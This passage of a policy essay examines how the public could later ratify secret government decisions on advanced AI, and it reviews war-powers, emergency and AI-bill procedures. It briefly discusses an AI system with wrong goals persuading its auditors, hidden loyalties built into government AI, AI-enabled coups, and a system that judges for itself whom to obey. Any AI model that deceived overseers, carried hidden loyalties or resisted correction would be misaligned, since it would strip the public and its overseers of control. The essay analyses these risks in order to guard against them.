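**Starting a secret state project** is the decision most like building the bomb, which South Africa shows a government can reverse. Congress could cut off the money, close the data centres and punish officials who had misled it, so a vote soon after the start could be a real ratification. Each month of secrecy makes this less likely, because the people running the project may make one of the other five decisions in the meantime. A vote to approve "the project" would then approve that decision too.

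**Handing AI research to AI systems** means letting them design and train their successors with little human direction. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. At first, people could stop the process by switching off the computers.

How long they would have depends on how fast AI advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI does as much research as humans do, its total research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow fivefold during a six-month delay in telling the public. Over a delay as long as the two years and seven months between Roosevelt's approval of the full-scale plants and Truman's announcement, it would grow more than four thousandfold. The estimate assumes that current trends continue, and capability does not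 rise in proportion to research effort.

Officials might also be unable to disclose what mattered because they didn't know it. In the house purchase, Daniel hid the surveyor's warning from Ruth, but he had at least read it. If AI systems had designed several generations of successors, even honest officials might not be able to tell the public how the latest one worked or what goals it had. They could not rely on the system's own account, because an AI system with the wrong goals could, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, try to persuade the people who audit it.

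**Choosing the values a dominant system acts on** is a decision that already occurs in smaller versions. An order for a model that rarely refuses is a decision about whose instructions the model should follow and when it should object. For now the Pentagon can retrain a model or change suppliers, so the choice is easy to reverse.

A decision to deploy an AI system would be much harder to reverse if that system, or copies of it, ran the army and advised most officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what such a system should do if it were instructed to follow both the Constitution and the president, and the two conflicted. If officials settled that question in secret, the public might learn the answer only during a crisis.

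Later approval could count only if the system accepted correction by a public that had changed its mind, a property researchers call corrigibility. But corrigibility has its own danger, because a system that obeys whoever holds the means of correction will obey a usurper as readily as a legislature. If the system is instead built to resist usurpers, it must judge for itself who is entitled to correct it, and it might judge wrongly. Nobody has settled this question, which is a good reason not to let a few officials decide it in secret.

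**Using AI against a rival state** covers everything from disabling a data centre to killing people. The military already uses AI models to analyse targets in Iran, according to The Decoder. A later vote could make the country share responsibility for an attack, as with the bomb, but it would not represent the people the attack had harmed. Congress could normally still investigate the attack and forbid another. The exception is a successful pivotal act, such as one government permanently disabling every rival's AI. Its citizens could still vote on what it had done, but foreigners could no longer respond, and the citizens would have to hope that their leaders gave up a position that nobody abroad could challenge.

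**Releasing a model's weights** is the hardest of the six decisions to undo, but it does little to prevent the public from judging it later. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Once people have copied them, no law can recall every copy. However, the public learns of the release at once and keeps its courts and elections, so it can still punish the developer, restrict the model's uses and prepare defences, unless the model helps somebody cause a catastrophe first.

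A company that releases a model's weights on its own behalf isn't acting in the public's name, so the public has nothing to ratify. The public can only permit, forbid or punish the release, as with any private act.

Keeping the weights secret also has a drawback, since it leaves control with whoever holds them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended open models by arguing that openness improves safety and security. The claim suits his business, and publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be a bad way to spread power. Still, officials who withhold a model to prevent misuse are also deciding who will have it, and the public should be able to judge that choice too.

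**Concentrating control in a few people** does the most damage to later judgement. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how it could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. AI that replaced them could be loyal to the leader alone. Insiders could also build hidden loyalties into systems that appeared to serve the government, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover.

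Such a group could still hold a vote, and might even win it honestly, but the vote would not be ratification because a refusal would change nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that nobody could count on better AI to restore the balance later, since the people who had taken power would control that AI too.

Some argue that power from transformative AI should be limited before anyone knows who will have it. Two countries that each see a 20 percent chance of dominating the world might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to offer that deal. Similarly, almost everyone in a country might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government.

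Leaders sometimes give power back, as a defender of temporary control could point out. De Klerk accepted an election he expected to lose, a year after he announced that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear bombs. But he had faced strikes, sanctions and unrest, and he could not govern for long without the cooperation of people who had withdrawn it. A ruler whose army and civil service were made up of loyal machines would feel much less of that pressure.

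## Procedures meant to keep a later vote meaningful

Any protection for a later vote has to be in place before officials take the step that the vote will judge. The simplest is a rule about what happens if the legislature doesn't vote. Some rules make a measure lapse unless the legislature approves it, while others let it stand until the legislature revokes it.

Gross refused to count silence as approval, and a deadline is the usual way to apply that principle. If the treasurer's land purchase becomes void on 30 September unless the owners endorse it, she has to call them together and persuade them. If the purchase instead stands until they cancel it, the owners have to organize the meeting, and any owner who does nothing in effect approves the purchase.

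### The 60-day limit on wars

Congress wrote a rule of the first kind into the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it passed over President Richard Nixon's veto a few months after the public learned that he had secretly bombed Cambodia for fourteen months. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if they need the time to leave safely, unless Congress declares war, specifically authorizes the operation or extends the deadline. Under another clause, an appropriation does not count as authorization unless the law states that it does, which would have ruled out any claim that "Expediting Production" had authorized the bomb.

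The War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline has sometimes given Congress a say. In 1983 it helped members bargain with Ronald Reagan, who accepted an 18-month limit on keeping marines in Lebanon. But presidents have found ways around it. Bill Clinton's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days, and his lawyers argued that Congress had authorized it by funding it, although the resolution says that funding doesn't count as authorization unless the law specifically says so. In 2011 Barack Obama kept bombing Libya past the sixtieth day because, he said, the operation was too limited to count as "hostilities", which Congress had not defined. The House then voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation, but on the same day it refused to cut off money for it. The bombing continued until October.

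The War Powers Resolution is weakest against secret operations. It covers the armed forces but not the CIA, because the Senate rejected an amendment that would have included the agency's paramilitary operations.

### Emergencies that outlast their causes

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency since 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely. A president must announce an emergency publicly and name the laws he is using, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. As enacted, the Act let a majority in both houses end an emergency without the President's agreement, and required each house to meet every six months to consider doing so.

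The annual deadline has been a weak check because the person who wants the powers also decides whether to renew them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Congress largely ignored the meetings it was supposed to hold every six months. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a different law, that Congress could not overrule the executive by a vote that never goes to the President. In 1985 Congress therefore amended the Act so that ending an emergency requires a resolution the President can veto.

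In 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused most of the money. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Under the 1976 text of the National Emergencies Act, the two votes would have ended the emergency without his signature.

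### Ackerman's rising majorities

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution*, a 2004 article written with terrorist attacks in mind. A president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two, after which they would lapse unless a majority of the legislature approved them for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 percent, then 70 percent, then 80 percent for every one after that. Ackerman would also give the opposition party a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency.

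| Rule | If Congress does not vote | Who can end the measure against the President's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | Forces must leave after 60 to 90 days | In law, either house, by withholding approval; in practice, whoever can cut off the money |
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | The emergency continues if the President renews it | A majority of both houses |
| National Emergencies Act since 1985 | The emergency continues if the President renews it | Two-thirds of both houses |
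| Ackerman's proposal | The powers end within two weeks | Half the members at the first vote; later just over 40, 30 and finally 20 percent |

Ackerman expected the rising threshold to make a president think about the next vote from the beginning, since he would soon need support from his opponents. The drawback is that a fifth of the members could end emergency powers while the danger was still real. Ackerman accepted that risk because he thought it more dangerous for emergency powers to become normal.

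South Africa's 1996 constitution contains a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it, and each later extension needs 60 percent. Such rules do little if the executive can choose a looser procedure, as the government did when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. It used a disaster-management law that let a minister renew the powers every month without a vote, and the state of disaster lasted about two years.

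A high voting threshold also doesn't help when legislators don't know what they are approving. When Congress extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2011, 62 percent of voting representatives and 76 percent of voting senators supported it, enough to pass Ackerman's second test. Many of those supporters did not know about the telephone records program, and the expiry date became useful only after Snowden revealed the program.

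The South African constitution partly addresses this by requiring a public debate before each extension. By contrast, U.S. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate released no comprehensive record of them. Both had urged Schumer to hold public hearings, so they are not neutral, but the missing record would matter if anyone later claimed that senators had given informed consent.

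### Staged commitments

A government could apply the same idea to a secret project by dividing it into steps. Officials could take the reversible steps in secret but would need open approval before the first irreversible one. Roosevelt drew a similar line between researching the bomb and producing it, but he reserved the decision to produce it for himself.

Officials might be allowed to hire AI researchers, buy chips and train a model in secret, but required to hold a public vote before letting AI systems design their own successors or command soldiers. The vote would not have to reveal how the systems worked. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would more directly protect the power to refuse by requiring companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down.

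Small reversible steps can add up to a commitment that is hard to abandon, as they had by the time Roosevelt approved the bomb plants. One answer is to cap the money or computing power a project may use before a vote. Computing power has the advantage of being measurable. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the most advanced AI, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. If 100,000 chips each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would reach that total in about 29 days. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, so outsiders could probably tell that somebody was able to exceed the threshold. They could not tell from its size what it was computing, and better training methods could produce a dangerous model below the cap.

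Voting itself need not take long, which matters because supporters of a secret project would object that a rival will not wait. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, and it authorized force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001 within three days. But the 2001 resolution had no end date, and presidents were still relying on it two decades later, so an authorization passed in a hurry particularly needs an expiry date.

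It's harder to answer the objection that the public might vote to stop while the rival goes on. A government could promise to wait only as long as its rivals do. OpenAI adopted a version of this in April 2025 in its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities. It said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm the change in risk and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. A competitor's release is public, but a foreign project's progress can be secret, so the evidence that a rival had stopped waiting would come from intelligence officials, who might well work for the same government that wanted to proceed. Letting opposition members examine that evidence would help, but it would not improve the evidence itself.

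The executive would also try to decide which steps counted as irreversible. The two laws from the 1970s do not define "hostilities" or "emergency," and presidents have interpreted both words to suit themselves. They would probably do the same with "irreversible." Congress could instead list the steps that officials may take in secret and require a vote for everything else. Any step that nobody had foreseen would then need approval, whereas a list of forbidden steps would go out of date as the technology changed.

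### Criteria published in advance

Before a crisis, officials can publish the criteria they will use to make decisions. Citizens can object to the criteria before any decision depends on them, and later compare what officials did with what they promised.

The United States did not do this with its review of new AI models. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models before releasing them widely. Officials kept the framework confidential. On 9 September, 28 organizations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts may need to stay secret but say that the government must disclose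 the standards and how the review works, and that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules. The request is reasonable, because a developer could cheat on a test if it knew the exact questions but gains much less from knowing which dangers the test covers.

Published criteria can still be too vague to restrain anyone. The FRONTIER Act, a bill written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the secretary of commerce halt work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending catastrophic risk, which leaves the secretary to judge how close the danger is.

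The stop orders would also lapse by default. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order. Work would resume if officials did nothing, which protects companies from an executive that acts too hastily. This default is right only if a needless halt is a worse mistake than a release nobody can reverse. Stop orders would also do little about a secret project that the executive runs, since a secretary of commerce is unlikely to issue one against the President who appointed him.

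A law requiring a vote before anyone built superintelligence would need its own definition of the term, because the executive branch now uses it for ordinary chatbots. Trump's order of 29 September made agencies call all AI "super intelligence" and directed an adviser to draft a legal definition of the term within 60 days. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order leaves unclear whether the draft will be public and that only Congress can change the definition in the statute.

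### Sealed records

If officials cannot publish their reasons at the time, they can write them down and have someone else keep the document until a fixed date. The record would include what they knew, what they expected and which alternatives they rejected. Because they would write it before they knew the outcome, later judges could assess the decision as it looked at the time, which should reduce the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. Stimson, by contrast, chose which papers to print after the war had ended well.

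Officials could publish a cryptographic hash of the record on the day they seal it, so that any later change could be detected. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. When the file is opened years later, anyone can recompute the string and check whether it matches the published one. A match would prove that nobody had altered the file since it was sealed, but not that it was complete or truthful in the first place.

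Someone could still refuse to open the record, or lose it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to share control of a secret. To let any three of five people open a file, the person sealing it picks a curve of the form y = s + ax + bx², where s is the key to the file and a and b are random, and gives each of the five one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore s, but two reveal nothing about s. If the five were a judge, an archivist, an inspector general and the two parties' leaders in the Senate, a president would have to win over three of them to keep the file shut. Any three could also conspire to open it early.

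The American record on fixed dates is mixed. In 1992 Congress ordered the government to release its files on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy by October 2017, unless the President certified that a particular delay was necessary. Trump and Joe Biden both delayed some of the files, and thousands of documents kept redactions until 2025. Still, the deadline forced each president to take responsibility for the delay, and by then the public had most of the collection. A 2009 order by Obama declassifies most historically valuable records after 25 years, but it does not override the secrecy Congress imposed on nuclear weapons data in 1946.

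Sealing a record takes a government almost no time, so the objection about rivals is weak here, though spies might steal the file. Setting a fixed date for opening it would also prevent the executive from choosing when to disclose. But a sealed record only allows people to judge the decision later. If the file opens after 25 years and the decision has become permanent, readers will learn who was to blame but won't be able to change the outcome.

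### Demands for consent before superintelligence

Some people want the public to decide before anyone builds the technology. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

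Under this proposal, silence would count as refusal, and both scientists and the public would have to agree. But the statement is only a few lines long and does not say how to measure buy-in or whether it must come from one country or all of them. Polls would be a poor measure, since the same Americans gave different answers about Hiroshima depending on the question. In a September 2026 survey cited in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That is evidence of unease, but the question did not ask people to accept or reject a particular policy.

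The midterm elections of November 2026 are slightly better evidence of the public's view. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The issue was prominent enough to meet Gross's condition for treating an election as a verdict, which the bomb did not clearly meet in 1948. But many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity prices, and no ballot included a question on whether to build superintelligence.

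Two bills would turn the demand into law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that can speed up AI research or break into secured computers. Existing systems arguably do some of this, so the pause might start immediately. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, until specified safeguards exist. It would also punish employees who deployed unauthorized systems, giving them a personal reason to refuse orders to do so.

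Neither bill would bind a foreign government, so the objection about rivals fully applies to both. A mistaken pause is easier to correct than most mistakes in this area, because it can be lifted as soon as people change their minds, unless a hostile country builds superintelligence in the meantime. The choice between the two defaults therefore depends largely on how likely people think that is, and on whether an agreement with the rival could prevent it.

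### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reports differ on whether chief executive Sam Altman or president Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls independently, and a committee of independent directors is to receive the reports.

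The companies did not agree to pause at any stage or to ask anyone's permission before building a more capable system. The reports go to each company's directors, and none of the four commitments requires the company to show them to Congress or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the document creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Joel Thayer, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, wrote in Townhall that the companies had agreed to embed evaluators inside their labs. The quoted text commits them to less, and an auditor chosen by the company may see only what the company shows. The accord therefore does little to help outsiders verify how far a company's AI development has progressed.

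Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The comparison is too generous, since the framers of 1787 had to submit their text to the people before it could govern anyone. The accord's signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn their commitments into law, and they set no date. For now, companies can stop complying without breaking any law. The accord may still gain force without a vote. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

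Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that on the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner needed unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked the request, objecting that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' principles but did not commit to any legislation.

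By early December Congress had still not put the accord into law, and AP found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. The FRONTIER Act is the closest candidate because it would require internal controls and independent audits. Obernolte introduced it in July, two months before the accord. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Trahan's plan to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which Obernolte had not yet accepted.

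Democrats won both houses in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Jones Walker, another law firm, notes in *AI After The Midterms* (2026) that this is too few to end a filibuster, which takes 60 senators, or to override a veto. The confidential review framework and the President's other AI policies remain in force unless he changes them or Congress passes a law against his wishes. If these policies had needed Congress's approval every year, 51 senators could have ended them. Ending them over his veto would take 67 senators and two-thirds of the House.

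Congress has more power over money, because most of the funds agencies spend on AI lapse unless both houses vote for them again. The Constitution sets the same default for the army by limiting its appropriations to two years at a time. That rule was in force throughout the Manhattan Project, and members renewed the bomb's funding on time without knowing what it paid for.
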